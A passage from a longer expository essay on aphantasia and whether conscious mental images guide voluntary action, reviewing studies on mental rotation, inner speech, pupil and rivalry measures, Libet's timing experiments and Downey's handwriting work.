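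Kay and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to their strategies. Greater caution would also make people slower and more accurate, and people who volunteered for a study because they lack the usual ability might well be careful. Either way, people clearly don't need to experience a mental picture to do mental rotation well. Pounder and colleagues also cite evidence that people totally blind from birth can do such tasks, presumably without any visual images.

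### Remembering what was there

Visual working memory keeps something a person has just seen available for a few seconds while they use it. People often describe doing this by holding a picture in mind. Jin, Hsu and Li (2024) reviewed 65 studies in *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* and found that people with aphantasia, who report no mental imagery, do about as well as others on simple working-memory tasks but worse on demanding ones that depend on remembering small visual differences. One person with aphantasia did worse than the comparison group only on the hardest trials.

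The differences are larger for events and scenes from the past. Studies fairly consistently find that people with aphantasia have poorer memory for events in their own lives. They also give fewer details when they imagine future events. In a study that asked people to draw scenes from memory, those with aphantasia drew fewer objects, used fewer colours and relied more on words. Two recent studies found no impairment in their memory for where things are. Galton's correspondent who could draw places without visualising them may have been unusually good at it, but he could still have been right about his imagery.

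These results make it hard to maintain that people with and without visual imagery differ only in what they say about their experience. But they don't establish that the lack of images causes the poorer memory. Poor memory might instead cause poor imagery, since someone who remembers less about a scene has less to build an image from, or another difference in the brain might cause both. Researchers also often measure autobiographical memory by asking people how good it is or by counting the details in what they say. A person who doesn't picture the scene may mention fewer colours and textures because they don't seem worth mentioning. Jin and colleagues cite one study that used both self-reports and objective tests of memory for objects and locations, and the objective tests found no deficit.

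### Imagined tunes and inner speech

James heard the word before he wrote it, so auditory imagery matters at least as much here as mental pictures. In *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*, Pounder, Eardley and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 people with aphantasia and 30 with typical imagery. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how vividly they could imagine sounds such as a children's choir. The median was 5.5 for typical imagers and 1.1 for people with aphantasia, although five people with aphantasia rated their imagined sounds at least as highly as the average typical imager did.

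Participants then saw the title line of a well-known song, such as "I wanna dance with somebody", with two syllables underlined. They had to run through the tune in their heads and say whether the second syllable was higher or lower than the first. An experimenter stayed in the room, out of sight, to make sure nobody hummed. For comparison, participants also judged pairs of real tones with the same differences in pitch.

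People with aphantasia and typical imagers did not differ reliably in accuracy or speed, even though those with aphantasia had less musical experience and knew the songs less well. The result was the same when the researchers limited the aphantasia group to the 21 people who reported the weakest auditory imagery. Both groups found the imagined tunes harder than the real tones, and typical imagers who reported more vivid sounds did slightly better on the imagined tunes.

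This study is the clearest example of a large difference in reports with little sign of a difference in performance, but its evidence for equal performance is limited. The data favoured no overall difference between the groups by about four to one. On the more relevant question of whether people with aphantasia were worse specifically at imagined sounds, the data favoured no difference by less than two to one. A larger sample might still reveal a difference.

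Participants also trained to recognise two speakers, then heard syllables that blended the two voices in different proportions. People with a clearer mental image of each voice should switch more sharply from hearing one speaker to hearing the other. The groups did not differ reliably here either, and across all participants the sharpness of the switch had no detectable relation to how vividly they imagined sounds. The task may not need an auditory image, in which case everyone should do equally well whatever images they have.

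Inner speech makes a bigger difference. In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech remembered fewer words and found it harder to judge whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They switched between tasks as well as the others did, although psychologists had thought that people often do this by silently telling themselves what to do next. Inner speech therefore seems to help people remember or compare the sounds of words, but there is less sign that it helps them do the right thing at the right moment.

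### What these studies tell us about movement

Nearly all of these experiments concern memory or problem solving. The participants also made voluntary movements, usually button presses, but the researchers used these only to record answers and took for granted that people with aphantasia could make them.

Pounder and colleagues recruited people for their auditory study through Facebook groups and Reddit, where members who have no visual images, and in many cases no auditory ones, presumably type messages to each other. That people with neither kind of image can type rules out any theory on which everyone must consciously experience a picture or sound of a word before typing it.

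Similar performance by people who report different visual imagery doesn't rule out James's theory, because he also allowed resident images, which are images of how a movement feels. People who can't picture their hand may still be able to imagine the feeling of moving it. Wright, Scott and Esselaar (2026), in *Motor imagery abilities in individuals who experience aphantasia*, questioned 194 people who all had the lowest possible VVIQ score. These participants reported more ability to imagine how a movement feels than how it looks, although they found both difficult. They may also have found it easier to imagine the feeling just after making the movement, which would fit James's view that the idea of a movement is a memory left by earlier movements. But the study measured only reported imagery, and a memory a few seconds old may not resemble whatever guides an ordinary act.

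Some people with aphantasia therefore still have a possible cue for movement. *No increase in corticospinal excitability during motor simulation provides a platform to*, a 2024 commentary, cites an estimate that 24% of people with aphantasia have no imagery in any of the senses, 30% lack only visual imagery, and the rest have some other combination. Those with no imagery at all would provide the best test of James's theory. If they could learn and perform movements normally, James would have to say that they had images they could not report.

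That test has hardly been done. In *Explicit and implicit motor simulations are impaired in individuals with aphantasia*, Dupont, Papaxanthis and colleagues (2024) measured the motor system's response while people imagined or watched a pinching movement, so the study doesn't show how well people with aphantasia can pinch. *Investigating the moderating effects of motor imagery on perceptions of observational learning* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly watched someone juggle two balls. Only three of them had aphantasia, and the researchers asked participants how confident they were that they could copy the movement, but didn't have them juggle.

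Bahmani, Taghi Ghare-Bagh and Nazemzadegan (2025), in *Attention and visual imagery*, studied a real skill by comparing groups of novice shooters. But they were interested in exceptionally vivid imagery and whether vividness changes the effect of what shooters attend to. Their question was closer to James's remark that an expert thinks only about the target than to whether someone can shoot without images.

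Some indirect evidence suggests that skill can vary independently of imagery. In *Constraints on hand-foot coordination associated with phase dependent modulation of corticospinal excitability*, volunteers coordinated a hand and a foot, and also imagined doing so. The vividness of the imagined movement did not correlate with the steadiness of the real one. *Coaching Imagery to Athletes with Aphantasia* reports that 27 of 329 athletes from nine sports had poor imagery or none. Those 27 had evidently learned to play a sport, but they may have learned more slowly than their teammates, and other people with poor imagery may have tried the same sports and given up. In *Invisible Rehearsal*, an interview with the Aphantasia Network, Dupont said that he would not be surprised to find people with aphantasia among the best athletes in the world, but only a comparison of actual skill could test that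 opinion.

### What follows when different images precede the same act

Suppose two people write "Peter", one after hearing the word inwardly and the other after noticing nothing. The inner sound may still have caused the first person to write the word, even though the second person wrote it without noticing any such sound. Similarly, a lift can carry someone to an office even though people can also take the stairs.

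People who report different imagery can perform alike, so no single kind of reported image is necessary for the act in everyone. This doesn't settle what an inner sound does in someone who has one.

Even the modest conclusion depends on the acts being the same and the images being different. Two people with the same score can still differ in speed, in the mistakes they make or in how they would cope with a harder version of the task. Researchers are also less certain of the images than of the scores, because they usually know about the images only from reports. *A mixed methods exploration of motor imagery in autistic and non-autistic adults* describes people who were all told to picture a movement. Some said they had imagined how it felt as well as how it looked, and others said they had seen nothing. As with Galton's correspondents, the difference might lie partly in the wording of their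 reports.

### Four explanations

The image may be a by-product, as Woodworth suggested. If so, people with and without images should perform alike, and they often do. Differences in memory don't refute Woodworth's suggestion, because the same process may produce both a rich image and a good memory.

Marks (2019), who devised the VVIQ, takes the opposite view in *I Am Conscious, Therefore, I Am*. He argues that imagery is essential to controlling behaviour, and says that vividness scores are strongly associated with performance on motor, perceptual and memory tasks. He also points out that athletes improve by rehearsing their movements in imagination. Vividness and performance could have a common cause, but the benefit of rehearsal is better evidence because athletes can choose whether to rehearse. It suggests that imagining a movement can improve later attempts at it. It doesn't follow that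 an image just before each attempt produces the movement.

Another possibility is that people who have images rely on them, while other people use a substitute. MX's piecemeal comparison of the cube figures is an example, as are the verbal notes that people with aphantasia use when they draw. Park (2019) uses MX's case, among others, to argue that people can succeed at so-called imagery tasks by reasoning without images. Substitutes would also explain why people with aphantasia are sometimes slower. But this explanation is too easy if we invoke a substitute whenever two groups perform alike. We need to know what the substitute is and what would interfere with it.

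Or everyone may use the same process, whether or not they report an image. Some philosophers think this process is unconscious imagery. One of them is Bence Nanay, whom Park was arguing against. Bach and colleagues take a similar view of movement. In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips proposes more specifically that people with aphantasia lack imagery of how objects look but keep spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they are arranged. He says the usual questionnaires don't ask about spatial imagery. His proposal would explain why MX's response times rose with the angle of the letters. But the evidence is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that people with aphantasia did as well as others on spatial imagery in some studies, better in some, and worse in others.

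Finally, people may have much the same images and describe them differently. After their experiment with tunes, Pounder and colleagues suggested that people with aphantasia may just have a higher threshold for calling an image vivid. Some people do seem to misapply the label. Jin and colleagues mention a survey in which 8.9% of adults said they had aphantasia, but only 1.5% qualified once the researchers also required a low VVIQ score. Still, differences in wording alone can't easily explain why people with aphantasia draw fewer objects from memory, or why their bodies respond differently in some tests of imagery.

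Different explanations may be true of different people or tasks. For mental rotation, the best guess is a mixture of substitutes and a spatial process that people don't experience as a picture. There is much less evidence about simple movements, and an image that precedes a simple movement could easily be a by-product.

### An invented experiment

An experimenter could learn more by disrupting the image. Suppose 100 people learn to tap patterns on a keypad they can't see. Fifty report picturing each pattern before they tap it, and fifty report no image of any kind. Both groups get 90% of the patterns right. The experimenter then disrupts visual images without affecting attention or finger movements. Assume accuracy falls by 20 percentage points when people lose something the task depends on.

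| Explanation | People who report a picture | People who report no image |
|---|---|---|
| The image is a by-product | 90% | 90% |
| The image works, and other people use a substitute | 70% | 90% |
| An unreported process does the work in everyone | 90%, or 70% if the disturbance also reaches that process | The same as the other group |
| Only the descriptions differ | 70% if the images do work, 90% if they don't | The same as the other group |

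If only the people who report a picture get worse, the best explanation is that their images were helping them and the other people had a substitute. The experimenter could check this by looking for the substitute, which is perhaps silently reciting the numbers of the keys. If so, repeating an irrelevant word aloud should reduce the score of the people without images to 70% and leave the other group at 90%. If each disturbance harms a different group, the results can't be explained by one group being easier to distract.

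If both groups get worse, either they share a process that they don't report, or they have similar images and describe them differently. More tapping won't show which is true. The experimenter needs some sign of the image that doesn't depend on the person's description.

If neither group gets worse, the image may be a by-product, but there are other possible explanations. The disturbance may not have affected a process that people used but didn't report. People who reported images may also have switched to reciting the numbers as soon as their images faded, in which case they might start more slowly or do badly only on the first few trials. Or the pattern may have been too easy for the disturbance to make a difference.

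*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (Logie, 2023) describes a real case of this last problem. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to remember letters or digits while they did a reasoning task. People could remember three items without getting worse at either task, but with six they got worse at both. An experimenter who had stopped at three would have concluded that the two tasks never compete for the same mental resources.

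Recording how the taps went wrong would also help. Tapping a different pattern suggests that the image helped people select the act, while starting late suggests that it helped them begin. If people tap the right keys but their fingers drift off the edges, the image may have helped guide the movement.

Logie objects more broadly to psychologists averaging the results of people who do the same task in different ways. In the invented experiment, if the picturers fall to 70% and the others stay at 90%, the average for all 100 people is 80%. An experimenter who never asked about imagery might conclude that visual images help everyone a little, when half the people lost 20 points and the other half lost none. The experimenter would have needed the reports to know which people to compare, although the reports could not have established that the images mattered.

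## Bodily and brain measures compared with the reports

Comparing people who report different imagery only works if their reports are true. Angell mostly suspected bad introspection in people who disagreed with him. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?*, argued that the problem is general, and that people may get basic things wrong even about an image they are having right now.

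### Schwitzgebel's case against the reports

In *Galton's Other Folly*, a draft book chapter, the philosopher Schwitzgebel asks his readers to form an image, such as the front of their house seen from the street. He then asks whether the chimney stays vivid while they think about the front door, and whether the parts of the image have colours before they think of giving them colours. He also asks whether the scene is flat, like a picture, and whether it seems to be located anywhere, such as inside the head or in front of the eyes. Most of the people he has interviewed got stuck on at least one question of this kind. He infers that people could easily be mistaken about their own images.

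The difficulty might lie in the wording of the questions. Someone can know exactly which shade of red they are looking at without knowing whether to call it scarlet or vermilion. Schwitzgebel replies that he is still uncertain when he puts the questions in his own terms, but he accepts that readers who feel no uncertainty will find the argument less convincing. He also assumes that people know they have an image and roughly what it depicts. James claimed little more than that when he said he heard a word before writing it.

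Schwitzgebel's other argument starts from how much the reports vary. One of Galton's correspondents said he could see every side of every object at once. A statesman told Galton that he sometimes hesitated in his speeches because he was trying to decipher a mental image of the manuscript, with its crossings-out. If people's images differed this much, we should expect their abilities to differ greatly too, and the statesman should have had an exceptional memory for the look of a page.

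Psychologists have searched hard for such differences. In 1995, Stuart McKelvie published a review, with a bibliography of more than 250 publications, of research on the VVIQ, the standard questionnaire on how vivid people's imagery is. He found no relationship between vividness scores and mental rotation, and only an inconsistent one with visual memory. Scores did correlate with the ability to recognise fragmentary shapes, but Schwitzgebel points out that all four studies behind that finding came from a single six-page article. He adds that some correlations would appear even if the reports were worthless. For example, a student who has just described herself as an excellent visualiser may try harder on a memory test.

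This argument assumes that vivid images would help people with the tasks. If images are by-products, as Woodworth thought, people with vivid images could describe them perfectly and still do no better than others. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe because it would leave a major mental faculty with almost no purpose. He may be right, but he can't use the usefulness of images to discredit the reports when their usefulness is part of the dispute.

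Schwitzgebel's most persuasive example concerns ordinary vision. Most people think they see a fairly wide area, such as a square foot of desk, in sharp detail at any moment. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) describes a test in which you fix your eyes on a point straight ahead, hold an unseen playing card out at the side and slowly bring it towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen. Schwitzgebel suspects that people overestimate the clear area because they check whether something is clear by looking straight at it, which makes it clear. Looking for a mental image could create one in much the same way.

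Schwitzgebel's critics think he goes too far. *Introspective Insecurity*, a reply to him, includes a speculative account of why some kinds of experience are harder to introspect than others. This seems sensible, since we can doubt whether an imagined chimney has faded without doubting that the person imagined a house.

### Asking at random moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that many people, perhaps most, don't know what their own experience is like, but he thinks they can learn to describe it. *Descriptive Experience Sampling* (Hurlburt, 2017) describes his method. A participant carries a beeper that goes off at random during her day, and each time she notes what was in her experience just before the beep. After about six beeps, and within 24 hours, interviewers go through the notes with her. They ask only versions of the question "What, if anything, was in your experience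 at the moment of the beep?" They don't ask about her images or her inner speech, because that would assume she had some. They repeat the procedure, typically on four to eight days, because they expect the early descriptions to be poor.

*Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2017) gives some very specific results from Susan, a participant who heard beeps while lying in a brain scanner. At one beep she was picturing her boyfriend and his mother on a hillside and inwardly saying something like "they *do* look like monkeys", but the words were only half there. At another she was saying a nearly complete sentence to herself, and at a third she was wondering, without any words, whether she and a friend would stay close. Susan made these distinctions herself, so the interviewers concluded that her experience varied, not just her way of describing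 it.

Hurlburt's method also gives different results from quicker ones. According to *Inner Speech*, a review of the subject, students in an early study who filled in a short questionnaire at each beep reported an interior monologue in about three quarters of their samples. With Hurlburt's method, the figure is only 20% to 25%. Hurlburt's explanation, which *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* repeats, is that many people believe they talk to themselves constantly and say so when the beeper goes off, but discover under closer questioning that they rarely or never do.

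He may be right, but the interviews could also teach people to apply the term more strictly. If a participant seems convinced that all thinking is in words, an interviewer may tell her that other people's thinking sometimes isn't. Hurlburt regards this as correcting a bias, but the same sort of guidance made the disagreement between Angell's laboratory and Woodworth's hard to interpret.

A brain scan can provide an outside check on reports of inner experience. Kühn, Fernyhough and colleagues (2014), in *Inner experience in the scanner*, trained one person in Hurlburt's method and then sampled that person's experience during nine sessions in a scanner. Brain areas involved in speech were reliably active at the moments when the interviews revealed inner speaking. The scans also supported the participant's distinction between speaking inwardly and hearing an inner voice. These results are encouraging,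 but they come from only one person. McKelvie (2018), in a commentary on Hurlburt's work, says that the method aims to describe experience faithfully. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tried the method together by interviewing a college graduate named Melanie. Piccinini recounts in a review of their book, *Describing Inner Experience?*, that they often disagreed about her reports.

Even a perfect description of this kind would be of limited help in explaining an act. Hurlburt's interviewers leave out the cause of an experience unless the person experienced the causation itself, which Hurlburt says is rare. A random beep will also seldom sound in the instant before someone moves.

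### Checking for an image without asking about it

Another approach is to measure the effects of a mental image on the body or on perception. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, treat physiological measures as a separate way of studying differences in imagery, alongside questionnaires and performance tests.

The best-known test relies on binocular rivalry. If one eye sees red stripes and the other sees green stripes running the other way, most people see one pattern and then the other, not a mixture. People who imagine the red stripes beforehand are more likely to see red first, an effect called priming. In *The blind mind* (2018), Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson gave this test to 15 people who said they had no visual imagery, a condition called aphantasia, and to 209 people from the general population. The group with aphantasia showed almost no priming.

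Participants still have to say which colour they saw, but they are describing a screen rather than a mental image. Researchers can also detect participants who simply name the colour they were told to imagine. On some trials they show both eyes the same pattern, half red and half green, and check whether participants keep answering "red" after imagining red.

The test also gives some support to people's descriptions of individual images. In *Evaluating the Mind's Eye* (Pearson, Rademaker and Tong, 2011), people rated the vividness of each image before the stripes appeared. The higher they rated an image, the more likely they were to see the imagined pattern first. They could therefore tell something about an image's strength before they knew what effect it would have.

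Pupil size is a measure that people can't easily control. Pupils shrink in bright light, and most people's are also smaller when they imagine something bright than when they imagine something dark. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, tested 42 psychology students and 18 people with aphantasia. Participants looked at one or four triangles, either bright or dark, for five seconds. The screen then went black for eight seconds to let any after-image fade. Finally, participants imagined the triangles against a plain grey screen while a camera measured their pupils.

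The students' pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. The pupils of people with aphantasia responded normally to real triangles, but showed no reliable difference between imagined bright and dark ones. The researchers' analysis favoured no effect over some effect by about three to one, which is not very strong evidence. For a single triangle, 11 of the 18 people with aphantasia showed either no difference or the reverse of the expected one, compared with four of the 42 students. The other seven had smaller pupils when imagining the bright triangle, but we would expect about half to do so by chance.

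Kay and colleagues argue that the people with aphantasia were making an effort, because pupils widen with mental effort and this group's pupils were wider when the task was to think of four triangles rather than one. The researchers couldn't completely rule out a lack of effort, because they didn't ask anyone afterwards which triangle they had been told to imagine. The people with aphantasia were also about 16 years older than the students on average, and pupils become less responsive with age, but a difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for age.

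When a student rated one image as more vivid than another, the student's pupils usually responded more strongly to it. But students with higher average ratings or higher VVIQ scores did not have stronger pupil responses than other students. People seem able to compare their own images with each other, but not with anyone else's. We should expect this if everyone, like Galton's correspondents, uses words like "vivid" on a private scale. The result also weakens Schwitzgebel's argument from the questionnaires, because reports can be a poor guide to differences between people and still be a fairly good guide to what one person experienced on one occasion.

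Measures of emotion also separate the groups. Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, had 22 people with aphantasia and 24 people with typical imagery read frightening stories, such as one about a shark, while electrodes measured how well their skin conducted electricity. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, so it is a rough measure of fear. Conductance rose steadily in the people with typical imagery and stayed almost flat in those with aphantasia. The groups reacted similarly to frightening pictures, so the people with aphantasia were capable of the response. Phillips notes that the experimenters also asked people to summarise the stories to check that they had understood them.

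Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, studied imaginal exposure, a treatment in which people think repeatedly about what they fear until the fear fades. They compared people with aphantasia, people imitating aphantasia and ordinary controls, and concluded that thinking about the feared thing without picturing it is enough to reduce the fear. If so, the flat response to the stories doesn't mean thoughts need pictures to affect the body.

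The measure closest to James's theory comes from Dupont and colleagues, who tested whether imagining a pinching movement prepares the hand to make one. A magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls the hand makes the hand muscles twitch, and the twitch is larger when the pathway to the muscles is more excitable. Imagining a pinch or watching someone else make one increased the twitch in a small group of people with typical imagery, but not in a small group with aphantasia. According to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, the twitch also did not increase in people with aphantasia when they read sentences about hand actions, such as pulling a hair off one's arm.

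On James's theory, the larger twitch looks like the idea of a movement starting to produce that movement. But people with aphantasia presumably pinch things every day. Either their motor system becomes ready in some other way when they really mean to move, or a real pinch doesn't require the effect that imagining one has in people without aphantasia. Everyone in the experiment was keeping still when the pulse arrived, so we can't tell from the results which is true.

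Together, these measures make it unlikely that people with aphantasia differ from others only in how they describe their experience. The evidence is less independent than the variety of methods suggests, because Pearson was an author of the rivalry, pupil and skin-conductance studies. Even so, a stricter use of the word "image" is unlikely to explain why the pupils of people with aphantasia did not respond to imagined brightness.

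### What the visual cortex contains

Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, asked people with and without aphantasia to imagine patterns while a scanner recorded activity in the early visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They then trained a computer program to decode this activity, meaning to work out which pattern a person was trying to imagine. The decoding worked in both groups, so the visual cortex held some information about the pattern even in people who said they saw nothing.

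A study of memory had a similar result. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* describes an experiment in which strong and weak imagers, including people with complete aphantasia, held images in memory for a short time. The researchers could reconstruct the images from brain activity equally accurately in both groups. The more information they found in this activity, the more precisely people remembered the image, so the activity might have been helping them remember.

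People with aphantasia seem to lack the effects that imagery usually has on binocular rivalry and the pupils. An unconscious image ought to have these effects too, so their apparent absence counts against the view that people with aphantasia have unconscious images, although the preceding results may seem to support it.

Defenders of unconscious imagery have tried to explain why. Bence Nanay suggests that when people with aphantasia form unconscious images on purpose, those images don't affect rivalry. Phillips objects that deliberate conscious images do affect rivalry, and that Nanay gives no independent reason to think unconscious ones differ. In 2025, Michel and colleagues compared aphantasia with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object but can often guess correctly where it is. They doubted whether people with aphantasia had followed the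 instructions in the other experiments, or had any incentive to use their imagery when the task didn't require it.

Phillips replies that the people in the pupil study were evidently trying, and that nobody had to be told to picture the frightening stories, because readers normally do so spontaneously. People with aphantasia also had no special incentive in the decoding experiment, yet their attempts to imagine left a trace in the visual cortex. If incentives were the explanation, he says, paying people with aphantasia to imagine something bright should make their pupils shrink. He thinks this is implausible, but the experiment would be easy to run.

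The details of the decoding results also count against a hidden picture of the ordinary kind. Phillips notes that brain activity was mainly on one side in people with typical imagery but on both sides in people with aphantasia. A program trained on brain activity from seeing the patterns could also recognise the imagined patterns in people with typical imagery, but not in people with aphantasia, so whatever the second group had was less like seeing. In another experiment, researchers could tell from activity in the early visual cortex what kind of sound blindfolded people were hearing, so this area can hold information that isn't a picture.

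The best interpretation at present is that trying to imagine something puts information into the visual cortex in both groups, but in a different form in each. Calling this information an unconscious image implies that it works like a conscious one, which we don't know. It could be the spatial imagery that Phillips thinks people with aphantasia retain.

Some reports of no imagery may also be slightly wrong. In a survey cited by Phillips, 30% of people with aphantasia who had the lowest possible VVIQ score said they had occasional brief flashes of imagery. Someone who has learned to think of themselves as having no images might not notice a flash just before a movement, or might not mention it.

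### What a matching measure leaves open

Even if brain scans or pupil measurements confirmed every report of an image, we still wouldn't know what the images do. The pupil's response, for example, has two possible explanations. Kay and colleagues suggest that imagining something bright may send signals back through the visual system, so that the region controlling the pupil responds as if there were real light. Alternatively, the brain may have stored the pupil's size along with the memory of the triangle, so that recalling the triangle produces both the image and the smaller pupil. In that case, the pupil might still shrink without the image.

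The same problem arises for an act. Suppose activity in the speech areas of the brain comes before both the inner sound of "Peter" and the writing. That activity might guide the hand through the sound, guide it independently of the sound, or not guide it at all. A scan could match the report perfectly in any of these cases.

The scanners used in these studies are also poorly suited to showing whether an image came just before a movement or just after it started, because they measure changes in blood flow, which lag seconds behind the activity of the nerve cells. Electrical recordings from the scalp are much faster. Their most famous use has been in studies of when people decide to move.

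### When people say they decided

The physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the original experiment in 1983 as *Time of conscious intention to act in relation to onset of cerebral activity*. Participants made a quick hand movement whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements. It is too faint to see clearly in a single recording, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

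When people said they hadn't planned the movement, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active. On average, people said they first wanted to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, which was roughly 350 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. Many readers concluded that the brain makes the decision before the person is aware of it.

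The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the wish, which came before the movement and could have been a necessary step between the early brain activity and the muscles. Libet also didn't ask whether people had pictured the movement or imagined how it would feel, so his results don't bear directly on James's images. The results concern only when people moved, since the participants had already agreed which movement to make.

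The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the reported time. Libet tested his participants' accuracy by giving them small pulses on the skin and asking when they felt them, and they were wrong by about 50 milliseconds on average. But timing a pulse is a different task from timing a wish, and there is no independent record of when the wish occurred.

In *We infer rather than perceive the moment we decided to act* (2009), William Banks and Eve Isham tested people's reports of when they decided to act by changing something that happened after the movement. People pressed a button whenever they chose and said when they had decided to press it. A tone sounded between 5 and 60 milliseconds after the press, which made the press seem slightly later than it was. The later the tone, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their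 muscles had started to act.

The tone couldn't have affected a decision that had already led to a press, so it must have affected the report. Banks and Isham concluded that people infer when they decided largely from when they seem to have acted. In a second experiment, participants saw their own hand on a video screen, sometimes delayed by 120 milliseconds, and the delay made the reported time of their decisions 44 milliseconds later. This is only about a third of the delay, so people may not rely solely on the apparent time of the movement. But a shift of 44 milliseconds is large when the whole interval between wish and movement is supposed to be about 200.

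If an event after a movement can change when people think they decided to make it, it might also change when they think they imagined it. Reports that an image came just before an act would then be less reliable. James reported imagining the sound of a word before he wrote it, and he could be right that he imagined the sound but wrong that it came first. Banks and Isham didn't test images, though, and an inner sound may be easier to time than a decision.

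The other half of Libet's comparison, the start of the readiness potential, is also less clear than it looks. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene argued that the early part of the build-up may not be preparation for the movement at all. In their model, activity in the brain wanders up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. At each small step in time, Δ*t*, the activity *x* changes by

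(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant input from the instruction to move at some point, and *kx* is a leak that grows as the activity rises. The last term is random noise, with *ξ* a new random number at each step and *c* setting the size of the noise. Without noise, the activity would level off at *I*/*k*, below the threshold, and the person would never move. With noise, the activity eventually crosses the threshold.

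Researchers who average recordings backwards from each movement select only the moments when the activity had just reached the threshold. The activity must usually have been rising before then, so the average shows a smooth build-up even if nothing was steadily preparing the movement. A share price that moves at random would show the same pattern. If we averaged the weeks before every occasion when it reached 100 dollars from below, we would see a steady rise, although nobody had planned it.

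Schurger and his colleagues tested an unusual prediction of the model. They interrupted people who were waiting to move spontaneously with a click at an unpredictable time, and asked them to respond to it as quickly as possible. People whose activity happened to be close to the threshold should respond fastest, so their recordings should show a slow build-up that began before the click. The recordings did show this. Other models might predict the same result, but the result is hard to explain if the build-up always means that a person has begun preparing a particular movement.

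On this account, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, which happens much closer to the movement than the start of the readiness potential does. The crossing is also closer to the time when Libet's participants said they wanted to move. This doesn't show that they timed the wish correctly, since a tone can easily shift such reports, or that the wish caused the movement. If the model is right, chance fluctuations largely determined when a person moved, and even careful introspection would not have found an earlier decision to report.

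## Experiments that change what guides the movement

Brain recordings can show what happens before a movement, but to find out what the movement depends on, an experimenter has to interfere with something that may be guiding it. The psychologist June Downey did this with handwriting in *Control Processes in Modified Handwriting* (1908).

### Images that took over the writing

Some of Downey's writers relied mainly on sight and visual images, and the others on how the movement of the hand felt. She then made writing harder by taking away their view of the page, disturbing the hand, or asking for mirror or upside-down writing.

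These changes interfere with different guides to the movement. Covering the eyes should hinder a writer who watches the line more than one who goes by feel, and disturbing the hand should hinder the second writer more. Mirror writing and upside-down writing are awkward for nearly everyone, because movements practised for years now produce the wrong marks.

Downey studied a writer with visual imagery. She judged that during normal writing this imagery was only a "pseudo-control", meaning that it accompanied the writing and seemed to guide it but did not. When she disturbed the hand, the imagery began to direct the writing.

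If she was right, the same sort of image in the same person can have no effect on the movement on one occasion and a large effect on another. The writer could truthfully say "I saw the word and then I wrote it" both times. An experimenter who managed to remove the image during ordinary writing would find no change, and might wrongly conclude that this writer never used visual images, even though the writer would need them when the usual way of guiding the movement was unavailable.

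The evidence is indirect, though, because Downey disturbed the hand and not the image. The writer may have paid more attention to the image once writing became difficult, while something else guided the movement. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to disturb both the hand and the image and see whether the writing failed. Showing how common such a change is would also require testing more than one writer.

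A more recent case suggests that mirror writing, at least, doesn't have to depend on picturing reversed letters. McIntosh (2014) tested KB, who can write forwards or backwards, upright or upside down, with either hand or both together. KB is mainly left-handed but normally writes with his right hand. Of his other ways of writing, mirror writing with his left hand looks most like his normal handwriting. When he uses both hands, he does better if they make mirror-image movements than if they move in the same direction.

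KB has no special talent for reading reversed letters, though we might expect him to if he were copying them from a picture in his mind. McIntosh concludes that his skill at mirror writing has a motor basis. But KB is very practised, and someone trying mirror writing for the first time might still need a picture.

Some writers in Angell's laboratory depended on the sound of the pen to guide their writing, although they would have dismissed it as a noise. Downey's writer, by contrast, had an image that seemed to guide the writing but did not.

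Speech depends on sound too. *Sensory Feedback Mechanisms in Performance Control* (Greenwald, 1970) cites experiments in which removing or altering what people heard of their own voices disrupted their speech, even though they had been talking fluently for years. An echo on a telephone line can have the same effect. Most people would probably not mention the sound of their own voice if asked what had guided their last sentence.

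### Using light to disturb an image

Keogh and Pearson (2011), in *Mental Imagery and Visual Working Memory*, came closer to disturbing the image itself. Earlier experiments had found that a bright background weakens the effect of an imagined pattern on binocular rivalry, where each eye sees a different pattern. Keogh and Pearson asked whether the same light would also make people worse at remembering what they had seen.

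Seventeen students saw two striped patterns, one after the other, and then a number indicating which to remember. Six seconds later they saw a test pattern and had to say whether it was turned 5 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise from the remembered one. On half the trials the background grew brighter during the wait and dark again before the test. The light therefore couldn't hide any of the patterns, and could affect only what the students were doing during the wait.

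Across all 17 students, the light made no reliable difference. Keogh and Pearson then divided them by how strongly imagining a pattern affected what they saw in the rivalry test. The seven with strong imagery remembered the patterns less accurately in the light, while the ten with weak imagery did not. The strong imagers remembered five-digit strings as well in the light as in the dark, so the light wasn't simply distracting them.

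The weak imagers still did well above chance. Keogh and Pearson suggest that these people described the patterns to themselves in something like words. These are the results that the invented keypad experiment would produce if images help the people who have them and other people use a substitute. They are some of the best evidence that an image can help someone do a task, because the experimenters changed something and only some people did worse.

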